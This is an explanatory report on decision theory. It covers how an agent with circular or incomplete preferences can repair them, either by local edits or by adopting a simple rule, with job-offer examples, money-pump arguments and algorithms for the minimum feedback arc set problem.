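# Repairing incoherent preferences: local patches or one simple principle

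## What are incoherent preferences, and what are the two ways to repair them?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it wants and believes. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Preferences can be inconsistent with one another, and in the classic case they form a cycle, as when an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. An agent that notices such a cycle has reason to change something. It can change only the few preferences that cause the problem, or it can replace the whole collection with a simple principle.

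### The basic relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard definitions, which start from the relation "at least as preferred as", written ≽. An agent *strictly prefers* X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Someone who would take a job at $90,000 over the same job at $60,000 strictly prefers the first. An agent is *indifferent* when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X hold, as they might for identical offers from two branches of one bank. When neither holds, the agent has a *preferential gap*. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an apple and an orange, which a person may find so different that neither seems better and yet they do not seem equal.

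An agent may pick either option whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, so the distinction has no practical content without a test. One such test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent will prefer one of the two bank offers once a dollar is added to it, but adding a dollar to the orange may leave the person as unable to decide as before. Gustafsson calls a small improvement a sweetening and a small worsening a souring, and defines a gap partly by its insensitivity to these changes. If every souring, however slight, would settle the choice, the two options count as equal.

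Preferences are *complete* when they have no gaps. Someone who can say of any two fruits in a bowl that one is better, or that they are exactly as good, has complete preferences over the fruit. It is much harder to say whether anyone ought to have complete preferences over everything. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and avoided the problem by applying their axioms only to sets of options that the agent can compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing would close. Its example of the last kind is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

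*Transitivity* is the condition that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. For example, someone with transitive preferences who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, also likes tea at least as much as cocoa. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, transitivity can require comparisons that the agent has no basis for making. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, gives the case of a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only as ranges and treats overlapping ranges as a tie. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and ties with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob is clearly better than Carol at English and clearly worse at maths, so she ranks them as equals. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann at least level with Carol.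 Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but is not rationally required to.

She would go wrong if she placed Carol *above* Ann, because the three would then form a circle: Ann above Bob, Bob equal to Carol, Carol above Ann. *Strong acyclicity* forbids only circles of this kind, in which an agent holds X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ and also Xₙ ≻ X₁. Bradley calls the condition Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, while Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses the term strong acyclicity. Plain acyclicity is weaker and forbids only circles in which every preference is strict. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one more grain than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a one-grain difference is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet strictly prefers the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains. Those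 preferences satisfy plain acyclicity but violate strong acyclicity. For an agent with no gaps in her preferences, strong acyclicity and transitivity are equivalent.

"Incoherent" has no settled meaning in this literature. Gustafsson argues that rationality also requires completeness, which would make any gap in a person's preferences a defect. This report calls preferences incoherent only when they violate strong acyclicity. By that definition, the teacher's ranking is coherent and the coffee drinker's is not. The definition leaves open whether gaps harm an agent.

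A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 0, since only their order matters. An agent has a utility function in this sense only if its preferences are complete and transitive, and with a finite number of options those two conditions are also sufficient. If an agent's preferences have gaps but no circles, we can still give X a higher number than Y whenever X ≻ Y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. A circle of strict preferences rules out even that, because an option in the circle would need a number higher than its own.

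### Four jobs in a circle

Suppose an agent has four job offers, which differ only in pay and in the number of free evenings they leave each week.

| Job | Pay (thousands of dollars) | Free evenings a week |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 90 | 1 |
| J2 | 80 | 2 |
| J3 | 70 | 3 |
| J4 | 60 | 4 |

The agent compares the jobs two at a time. When the pay differs by only ten thousand, it regards the difference as minor and goes by evenings, so J2 ≻ J1, J3 ≻ J2 and J4 ≻ J3. When the pay differs by more, it goes by pay, so J1 ≻ J3, J2 ≻ J4 and J1 ≻ J4. Each of the six judgments has a respectable reason, but together they contain several circles, such as J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2.

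The psychologist Amos Tversky studied preferences of this kind. They come from a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, which is to decide by one dimension when the options differ enough on it and otherwise by another. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats candidates who score within three points of each other as equally intelligent and takes the more experienced one. This is a sensible way to handle noisy information, but it produces circular preferences.

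Tversky tested whether people really choose like this, using five gambles. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Subjects saw the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences easy to ignore. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight showed the expected pattern in a first session and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose twenty times between each pair. Six of the eight had intransitive preferences, with majority choices that ran in a circle. They went by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Tversky had picked these eight for their tendency, so the result does not estimate how common circles are. He wanted to see whether reliable circles could be produced at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined his data in *Transitivity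 of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference is still lacking. The four jobs example does not depend on who is right, since it is about what an agent should do if it does find itself in a circle.

The circle is a problem even if nobody tries to profit from it. Davidson and colleagues proposed that a choice is rational when the agent prefers no other option to the one it chooses. None of the four jobs meets this condition, because the agent prefers another job to each of them: J2 to J1, J3 to J2, and J1 to both J3 and J4.

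Someone else can also exploit this. Suppose the agent has J2, and a broker offers to replace it with J3 for a dollar. The agent values the extra evening at more than a dollar, so it pays. The broker then offers to replace J3 with J1 for another dollar, and the agent accepts because J1 pays twenty thousand more. Finally, the broker offers to replace J1 with J2 for a third dollar, and the agent accepts to gain an evening. It now has the job it started with and three dollars less. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept.

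Davidson and colleagues, who credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration, told a story about Mr. S. and a cynical department head. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He would give up $500 in salary for one step in rank, but not $1,000 for two. The department head charges him $25 for each step up to full professor, then points out that he would rather have the assistant professor's salary.

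Both stories depend on the agent being willing to pay at least a small amount for each swap it favours, whatever it has already paid. That is easy to accept when the payment is a dollar and thousands in salary are at stake. A more serious objection is that an agent who foresaw all three offers would not accept them all. It would see that the second trade leads to the third, which would leave it with J2 at a loss, so it would take J3 and stop. Gustafsson concedes this and rearranges the offers. Applied to the jobs, the new scheme works as follows.

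1. The broker asks for a dollar to leave the agent in J2 and go away.
2. If the agent refuses, the broker offers to swap J2 for J1, free of charge.
3. If the agent refuses that as well, the broker offers to swap J2 for J3, also free, and there are no further offers.

The agent knows all this in advance and works backwards. It would accept the third offer, since J3 ≻ J2. At the second offer it is therefore effectively choosing between J1 and J3, and it would take J1. That makes the first offer a choice between J2 less a dollar and J1. The agent prefers J2 to J1 by far more than a dollar, so it pays, although refusing every offer would have left it with J2 at no charge. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss, which is one dollar instead of three only because the broker asked for one. The argument needs its own premises, mainly that at each offer the agent considers only the options still open to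 it. If those premises hold, the agent loses money because of its preferences, not because it fails to look ahead.

### Local repair and compression

One way for the agent to repair its preferences is to reverse the single judgment J3 ≻ J2 and keep the other five. This gives the complete ranking J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3. The ranking is slightly odd because the agent still ranks J1 against J2, and J3 against J4, by evenings, but now ranks J2 against J3 by pay, even though the difference in pay is the same in all three cases.

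An agent bothered by that might see no reason to single out one close call, and so withdraw all three. It then holds only J1 ≻ J3, J1 ≻ J4 and J2 ≻ J4, with no judgment between J1 and J2, J2 and J3, or J3 and J4. This gives up more judgments than necessary but adds no new ones, whereas reversing a judgment always adds one. *Changes in Preference* (Hansson, 1995) calls acquiring a preference *revision* and ceasing to hold one *contraction*.

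Or the agent could decide only that more pay is better, which gives the ranking J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 ≻ J4.

| Change | Resulting preferences | Kept | Reversed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse J3 ≻ J2 | J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Withdraw the three one-step judgments | J1 ≻ J3, J1 ≻ J4, J2 ≻ J4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Adopt "more pay is better" | J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 ≻ J4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first two changes are *local repairs*, in which the agent withdraws or reverses as few judgments as will remove the inconsistency and leaves the rest alone. Which repair is smallest depends on how one counts withdrawals against reversals and on whether similar cases must be changed together. Finding the smallest change is a separate problem, which Alechina, Liu and Logan's *Efficient minimal preference change* approaches in the spirit of belief revision theory.

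The third change is *compression*: the agent replaces many judgments with a short rule that reproduces most of them, though only half in this small example. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* (2023) describes this kind of process, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In doing so, the agent gives up some of what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of its existing values and goals. The loss in this example is that free evenings, which used to decide three of the six comparisons, now decide none.

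In return, the agent gets a rule that also ranks jobs outside the original four. If a fifth job pays $100,000 and leaves no free evenings, the rule ranks it first, whereas neither local repair determines its place. But a simple rule can still be incoherent. The agent's original habit was to choose the job with more free evenings unless the difference in pay was large, and then to choose the one that paid more. That was also a short rule that could rank the fifth job, and it produced the circular preferences.

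All three repairs remove the cycle, but they leave the agent with very different preferences. If it reverses one judgment, it still cares about evenings, though inconsistently. If it leaves gaps, it has no view on half the comparisons it once made. If it adopts the rule, it has a view on every comparison but cares only about money. Losing a dollar to the broker is a reason to change in all three cases. Which kind of repair does the money pump justify?

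## How little must an agent change to be safe from money pumps?

The answer depends on the kind of money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. In a *non-forcing* pump, rationality permits the agent to go along at every step but also permits it to refuse at one or more of them. The broker who gets a dollar out of the agent with circular preferences has a forcing pump. A broker with a non-forcing pump can't count on a profit, because the agent may refuse a step and leave the broker with an ordinary trade that brings in nothing.

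### What a circle costs

The agent in that story holds J2. The broker asks for a dollar to go away, then offers J1 for J2, and finally offers J3 for J2. If the agent does not pay, it ends up with J1, J2 or J3 for free, and it cannot reach any of these without going against a strict preference:

- To keep J2, it must refuse J3 at the last offer, although J3 ≻ J2.
- To get J3, it must refuse J1 at the second offer, although J1 ≻ J3.
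- To get J1, it must refuse to pay at the first offer, although it prefers J2 less a dollar to J1.

Decision theorists call reasoning back from the last offer *backward induction*. Earlier pumps of this kind required the agent to predict what it would do at offers it could reach only by choosing irrationally, but an agent that has already chosen irrationally has little reason to trust its later choices. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this problem by arranging the offers so that backward induction always recommends a move that ends the dealings. The agent then has to trust only the choices it could reach rationally.

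The broker's three offers have this form, because accepting any of them ends the dealings. An agent that trusts itself only where it has made no mistake still concludes that refusing J1 would be a mistake, and therefore that refusing to pay would be too.

The agent can lose much more than a dollar. If its preferences stay the same after each small payment, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the agent pays over a million dollars at the start. Nobody is likely to meet such a broker, but he thinks this is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to face. It is less clearly irrelevant for an agent that only wants to keep its money, since the agent may lose none if nobody ever exploits its circular preferences.

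An agent whose preferences form a circle can lose money even if most of the links are indifferences, as they are for the coffee drinker with her thousand cups. Suppose someone pays her a hundredth of a cent for each move to the next cup. The bonus turns every indifference into a strict preference, and after 999 moves she has earned about ten cents. If she would pay a dollar to have the unsweetened cup back, her preferences over cups with bonuses form a circle of a thousand strict preferences, and Gustafsson's pump works on circles of any length. Plain acyclicity is therefore too weak to protect an agent from money pumps.

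### One withdrawn judgment

There are three circles among the four jobs: J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2, J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J4 ≻ J3, and J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4. All of them contain J3 ≻ J2. If the agent withdraws that judgment without replacing it, no circle is left and the other five judgments stand. By the first proposition in Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, this is enough to protect the agent from every forcing pump, provided that chance plays no part in the outcome.

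The proposition concerns an agent that chooses by *strong maximality*, a rule Bradley proposed for preferences with gaps. The agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another option on offer. It then eliminates any option that it regards as equal to one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. It may choose any option that is left. For example, the teacher who ranks Ann above Bob, and Bob equal to Carol, may have one prize to give. She eliminates Bob because Ann ranks above him, and then Carol because she is Bob's equal, even though the teacher has no view on how Carol compares with Ann. A rule that only eliminated options ranked below others would allow Carol to win but not Bob, which is odd if the two are equals. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves at least one to choose if and only if the preferences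 are strongly acyclic. In the original circle, the agent eliminates all four jobs at the first step.

The proof of Petersen's proposition is short. Suppose an agent's preferences compel every trade in a series, and the series leaves the agent with something worse than it started with. Each new holding then ranks above the previous one, either directly or through a chain of options that the agent regards as equal. The first holding also ranks above the last, because the agent made a loss. These preferences form a circle that contains a strict preference, which strong acyclicity forbids.

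This proof does not require the agent to have foresight. Petersen deliberately assumes a *myopic* agent, which treats each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get. Looking ahead would not protect an agent whose preferences contain a circle. Without a circle, even a myopic agent cannot be forced through a money pump.

Strong acyclicity also matters because Suzumura proved, in a theorem Bradley cites, that an agent's preferences have a complete and transitive *extension* if and only if they are strongly acyclic. An extension adds judgments where there were gaps, withdraws none, and turns no strict preference into an indifference.

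In a complete and transitive ranking, a chain X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ implies X₁ ≽ Xₙ, so the ranking cannot also contain Xₙ ≻ X₁. An agent with such a circle must therefore give something up before it can have a complete and transitive ranking. Conversely, if an agent's preferences are strongly acyclic and there are finitely many options, it can reach such a ranking without giving anything up. It first adds every judgment that transitivity implies, which in the teacher's case puts Ann above Carol. Because there was no circle, none of these additions cancels a strict preference. If gaps remain, the agent closes one in either direction, adds whatever follows, and repeats until the ranking is complete.

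The agent that withdrew only J3 ≻ J2 has exactly one such extension, J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3. That is the ranking it would have reached by reversing the judgment outright. The agent that withdrew all three one-step judgments has more freedom. Leaving ties aside, it can complete its preferences in five ways:

- J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 ≻ J4
- J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J4 ≻ J3
- J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J4
- J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J4
- J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3

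The first is the simple rule that more pay is better, and the last is again the result of reversing J3 ≻ J2. Both are immune to forcing pumps, and so is the incomplete ranking they extend. Avoiding forcing pumps therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the simple rule to the local repair, or to complete its preferences at all.

### Pumps that only permit a loss

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still end up with something it likes less than what it started with. Suppose the agent that withdrew three judgments and kept J1 ≻ J3, J1 ≻ J4 and J2 ≻ J4 has J1, and the broker offers J2 in exchange. The agent ranks neither above the other, so it may accept. The broker then offers J3 for J2, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. It now has J3, although it prefers J1. The pump is non-forcing because the agent could have refused either offer without going against any preference.

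Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a version that can go on indefinitely. In the jobs example, the agent starts with J2 and swaps it for J3, because it has no view on which is better. It then pays ten cents to swap J3 for J1, because J1 ≻ J3. Finally, it swaps J1 for J2, again because it has no view on which is better, and is back where it started with ten cents less. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, however many times it repeats the cycle.

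Bales and colleagues nonetheless think that gaps can be rational, and they leave this problem aside. They suggest that an agent might avoid it by committing to plans, or by considering its past decisions when it makes new ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked out a policy of the second kind, under which an agent that has turned down an option X never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X.

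With this policy the agent may swap J1 for J2, but it must then keep J2 and refuse J3, because it has turned down J1 and J1 ≻ J3. In the repeated version it can swap J2 for J3 and then pay ten cents to get J1, but it cannot repeat the cycle. Returning to J2 would leave it with J2 less ten cents, which is worse than the J2 it gave up at the start. It stops with J1, which it does not rank below J2 even after the payment.

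The agent can refuse J3 without acting against its preferences, since it does not prefer J3 to J2. Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. Suppose also that, once it has moved on, the policy makes it choose C although it prefers B. The policy can do this only by ruling out B, which means that A ≻ B. Since B ≻ C, transitivity gives A ≻ C. The agent could therefore have foreseen that moving on would leave it with something worse than A, and it would have kept A. So this conflict between the policy and the agent's preferences cannot arise. The same reasoning covers longer series of choices.

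The job example shows why the assumptions matter. The agent that made the smallest possible repair, withdrawing only J3 ≻ J2, still holds J2 ≻ J1 and J1 ≻ J3. It has no preference between J2 and J3, so its strict preferences are not transitive. Suppose it can keep J2 or move on to a choice between J1 and J3. It does not object to getting J3 instead of J2, so it might move on. The policy then forbids J1, because the agent has turned down J2, which it prefers to J1. The agent must therefore take J3, even though it still prefers J1 to J3.

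Surprises can also leave an agent with no permitted option. Suppose the agent that withdrew three judgments gives up J1 for J2, and J2 then unexpectedly falls through, leaving only J3 and J4. The policy forbids both, because the agent prefers J1 to either. Thornley replies to cases like this that if an agent loses out because it did not know what was coming, the fault may lie in its knowledge and not in its preferences. That seems a fair defence of the preferences, but it does not much help an agent that has to deal with surprises.

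### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen proposes a rule that needs only strong acyclicity. *Dynamic Strong Maximality* applies Bradley's rule to whole plans and adds a way of breaking ties. For the agent that has J1 and expects offers of J2 and then J3, it works like this:

1. The agent lists the plans open to it and where each one leads. It can keep J1, swap once and have J2, or swap twice and have J3.
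2. It applies strong maximality to the list. J3 drops out because J1 ≻ J3, and the agent may pursue either of the other two.
3. If it swaps J1 for J2, it applies strong maximality again at the next offer. Only J2 and J3 are now open, and since it ranks neither above the other, both pass.
4. Among the plans that pass, it drops any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point. J2 passed at the start and J3 did not, so J3 drops out.

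The agent keeps J2, as it would under Thornley's policy. The two rules differ in the harder cases. When the agent that withdrew only J3 ≻ J2 has to choose between keeping J2 and moving on to J1 or J3, it compares all three at the start. It rules out J1 because J2 ≻ J1, and J3 because J1 ≻ J3. It therefore keeps J2 and never reaches the choice where Thornley's policy made it act against a preference. Step 4 also compares only plans that are still open and that the agent's present preferences allow. It can rule out some of these plans, but not all of them.

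Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump works on it either. Since theorists disagree about how an agent should choose over time, he examines the rule under three approaches.

A *naive* chooser looks at all the plans now open, starts on one that it finds acceptable, and does not ask whether it will later want to carry it out. Under certainty, a naive chooser that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality is consistent over time. If a plan is acceptable at the start, the rest of it is still acceptable later, and the agent never comes to accept a continuation that it would have rejected at the start. It can therefore reach only outcomes that passed the initial comparison. Petersen extends this result to choices that involve chance, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.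 He also assumes that the agent's preferences over plans stay stable.

A *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction. This is awkward for an agent with gaps, because it cannot predict which of two acceptable options it will choose later. One remedy is to work out what to do assuming it will pick the first, then assuming it will pick the second, and compare the results. Petersen shows that this method, combined with ordinary strong maximality, does not protect every agent whose preferences are strongly acyclic. Backward induction compares options locally, and an option can pass a local comparison but fail a wider one. For example, J3 passes against J2 alone but fails once J1 is included. If the agent uses Dynamic Strong Maximality instead, it ends up with an outcome that passes the full comparison. The corresponding result for uncertain cases holds even if the probability of an event depends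 on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

A *resolute* chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. It never carries out a plan that was inferior when it chose, so Petersen gives no separate proof of consistency for this case.

### Resolute choice and agents with circles

If resoluteness protects agents with gaps in their preferences, it might also protect agents with circular preferences. The agent with the original six preferences could resolve to refuse all the broker's offers and keep J2 for free. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly argues that an agent that remembers how it got to the present offer, and knows what the broker is doing, can refuse a trade it would otherwise like because it cares about the final outcome.

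The plan saves the dollar, but at the last offer the agent has to refuse J3 even though it prefers J3 to J2. None of the three ways of not paying described above is without a drawback for this agent. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also keep to its plan, and it never has to give up something it prefers.

Gustafsson considers several accounts of resolute choice and rejects it for agents with circular preferences. On the most direct account, the agent follows its plan against its preference. He replies that its preferences already reflect everything it cares about, so it has no reason left to refuse J3. It adopted the plan to do better than paying a dollar, but at the last offer the alternative to the plan is J3.

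On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that at the last offer it wants to keep J2. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the pump, but thinks that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape, there was something wrong with them. This seems right, because an agent that stops preferring J3 to J2 has in effect repaired its preferences, though perhaps only while the broker is around.

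Gustafsson argues that if adopting the plan makes it impossible for the agent to depart from it, then the agent has an option that was not in the original problem, which is to bind itself in advance. A version of the pump in which binding is expensive enough would still work.

On the most interesting account, the agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not falling victim to a pump. At the last offer it then chooses between J2 with the plan kept and J3 with the plan broken, and it may well prefer the first. If the outcomes are described this way, the agent's preferences may not be circular. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because by the last offer the agent's reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which puts no limits on what an agent may care about.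 Someone who holds the formal view can reject his answer, but if every change in circumstances can count as a different outcome, no pattern of choices will ever show that an agent's preferences are circular.

On the remaining account, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from money pumps, but not an agent with circular preferences, which prefers J3 at the last offer and so departs from its plan.

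### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson nevertheless thinks that gaps are irrational. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so a rational agent need not have compared everything already. A calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display without storing all the answers, and an agent could have complete preferences in a similar way. Bales and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a finite mind could not keep infinitely many preferences consistent. They also have a simpler argument from ordinary cases. If someone is torn between bowling and a picnic, learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents, and is still torn, it is hard to see what they have done wrong.

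The case for completeness starts from a non-forcing pump. Suppose the agent that withdrew three judgments has J1 and can swap it for J2, and then swap J2 for J1 less a dollar. It has no view on how J1 compares with J2, and a dollar either way does not change that, so it may accept both swaps. It would then have paid a dollar for a job it could have kept for free. Gustafsson considers this sequence of choices irrational. He also holds that if an agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, an irrational sequence must include at least one irrational choice.

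Gustafsson argues that the second choice cannot be the irrational one. By then J1 at full pay is no longer on offer, and the agent does not prefer J2 to J1 less a dollar. He relies on a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it passed up earlier. The lost dollar is therefore a sunk cost, and the irrational choice must be the first one. Since a choice cannot become irrational because of what the agent does later, the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps J2.

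The result is a principle of precaution. An agent should not give up an option to face a later choice that might leave it with a slightly worse version of the same thing, unless the other possible outcome is one that it prefers to what it has now. An agent that follows this principle is safe from the two swaps. But the principle itself makes a forcing pump possible. Suppose the agent has J1, and the broker makes up to four offers, each of which ends the dealings if the agent accepts:

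1. Keep J1 and pay one dollar.
2. Keep J1 and pay two dollars.
3. Swap J1 for J2.
4. Swap J1 for J2 less a dollar.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might choose either J1 or J2 less a dollar. At the third, it can take J2 for certain or go on and risk getting J2 less a dollar. Going on cannot get it anything it prefers to J2, so under Precaution it takes J2. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between J1 less two dollars and J2, and it might choose either. At the first, it can take J1 less one dollar or go on and risk getting J1 less two dollars, with no chance of anything it prefers to J1 less one dollar. So it pays a dollar for J1, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers.

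If this argument works, an agent with gaps is no better off than an agent with a circle, and withdrawing judgments is not enough to repair its preferences. But the argument depends heavily on separability, which Thornley's and Petersen's rules both violate. An agent that follows either rule can safely refuse the first offer, because it knows that once it has turned down J1 less one dollar, it will not accept J1 less two. Likewise, once it has turned down J2, it will not accept J2 less a dollar. It can keep J1 or take J2, and it pays nothing in either case.

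Gustafsson agrees that the Conservative Approach would block his argument if rationality required agents to follow it, but he sees no such requirement. Suppose the agent planned to keep J1 and has reached the fourth offer. Its only reason for not planning to take J2 less a dollar was that it could have had J2 at full pay. That option is now gone, and Gustafsson sees no reason for the agent to still care about it.

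One reply is that the agent doesn't need a requirement; it only needs to follow the policy and know that it will. Gustafsson's argument makes no assumptions about what the agent expects to do, so it implies that an agent that is certain to keep J2 at the second of the two swaps is still irrational to accept the first. That is hard to accept, because if the agent is certain to end up with J2 and does not rank J2 below J1, it is not clear what it should take precautions against.

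The comparison with sunk costs is also weaker than it looks. People who finish a dull film because they have paid for the ticket give up something they would now rather do. But an agent that refuses J2 less a dollar isn't giving up anything it prefers. Its preferences don't settle the choice, so it has to decide some other way, and a way that saves it a dollar seems at least as good as tossing a coin.

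Precaution at the third offer has a further problem. The agent is supposed to take J2 because going on carries some risk of ending up with J2 less a dollar. Suppose going on gives a 99 per cent chance of J1 and a 1 per cent chance of J2 less a dollar. If the agent were indifferent between J1 and J2, that small risk would make it prefer J2. But the agent has a gap between them instead, so making one option slightly worse does not always make it prefer the other. If taking a dollar off J1 for certain does not make the agent prefer J2, a 1 per cent chance of getting J2 less a dollar hardly seems enough to do so. To reason this way is to treat the gap as a tie, and an agent that does not do that has no reason to accept J2 at the third offer or to pay the dollar at the first.

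## How does an agent repair its preferences locally, and where do such repairs break down?

With a handful of options, an agent can find the smallest local repair by hand:

1. List every circle.
2. Find the smallest set of judgments that includes at least one from each circle.
3. Withdraw those judgments or reverse them.

Reversing the judgments in the smallest set never creates a new circle. Once the agent has withdrawn them, it can rank the options in a way that agrees with every judgment it still holds. Each withdrawn judgment must contradict that ranking, since otherwise the agent could have kept it and the set would not have been the smallest. Reversing a withdrawn judgment therefore makes it agree with the ranking.

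*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the same problem in sport. After every player has played every other, the organisers want the ranking with the fewest upsets, meaning matches in which the lower-ranked player won. In graph theory, the players are points and the results are arrows, and a *minimum feedback arc set* is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle.

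### Counting the edits

Changing one of the agent's six pairwise judgments about the four jobs is enough to remove all three preference cycles. That judgment has to be J3 ≻ J2, the only one that all three cycles share.

Suppose twenty jobs follow the same pattern. Pay falls from $250,000 to $60,000 in steps of $10,000, while free evenings rise from one to twenty a month. The agent judges all 190 pairs of jobs. It prefers the job with more free evenings in the 19 pairs of neighbouring jobs, and the job with higher pay in the other 171.

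Every circle climbs the pay scale one job at a time, then drops from its best-paid job to its worst-paid in a single step, as in J5 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J5. It climbs one place at a time because the agent prefers a worse-paid job to a better-paid one only when the two are neighbours on the pay scale. The climb therefore includes every job between the lowest and the highest, and since a circle cannot include a job twice, none is left for a stop on the way down. There is exactly one such circle for each of the 171 pairs that the agent ranks by pay.

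Every circle contains at least two one-step judgments in a row, so the agent can break them all by giving up every second one-step judgment, from J3 ≻ J2 and J5 ≻ J4 up to J19 ≻ J18, which takes nine edits. Eight would be too few, because the agent must give up at least one judgment from each of nine circles, no two of which share a judgment. The first connects J1, J2 and J3, the second J3, J4 and J5, and so on up to J17, J18 and J19. If the agent reverses the nine judgments, it gets the ranking J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 ≻ … ≻ J20 ≻ J19 and keeps 181 of its 190 judgments, whereas the rule that more pay is better would change nineteen.

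The regular pattern makes this case easy. In general the problem is NP-hard, even when the agent has ranked every pair, so no known method finds the smallest set of edits in every case without becoming impractically slow as the number of options grows. The number of separate circles always sets a minimum for the number of edits, as it did here, but more may be needed. Song and colleagues give fast exact methods for rankings that avoid four particular patterns, and they cite a method by Mathieu and Schudy that gets as close as one likes to the smallest repair in reasonable time.

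The difficulty also depends on how many judgments need to change. *Maximal and maximum transitive relation contained in a given binary relation* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) discusses the related task of making a set of preferences transitive by adding or deleting as few judgments as possible. That task is NP-hard too, but the running time of one exact method grows exponentially only with the number of edits, and with the cube of the number of options. An agent with a thousand options and three bad judgments can therefore probably find its smallest repair, while one with hundreds of bad judgments may have to settle for an approximation.

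### What the smallest repair leaves open

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies an approximate repair of this kind to language models that act as judges. These judges compare candidate answers two at a time, and their verdicts are used to train another model. When the tested judges compared four answers to each question, their verdicts contained a circle in 5 to 9 per cent of cases.

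One method builds a ranking step by step. It puts an answer at the front if no remaining answer beats it, and at the back if it beats none of them. If there is no such answer, it next places the one whose wins most exceed its losses. It then discards every verdict that contradicts the ranking. Models trained on the remaining verdicts did somewhat better than models trained with other ways of combining verdicts, though in some cases by less than the margin of error.

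This method can miss the smallest repair even with four options. J1 and J2 both start with two wins and one loss. If the method places J2 first, it discards only J3 ≻ J2, but if it places J1 first, it always discards two judgments.

Liu and colleagues treat circles as the result of random error, and argue that a judgment that belongs to many circles is more likely to be a mistake. That is a good reason to discard it if the judge errs at random, but the agent with the four jobs does not. J3 ≻ J2 belongs to all three circles because it is in the middle of the list, and the agent holds it for the same reason as J2 ≻ J1 and J4 ≻ J3. Discarding it would remove all three circles, but that is no evidence that it is less sincere or less well founded than the other judgments.

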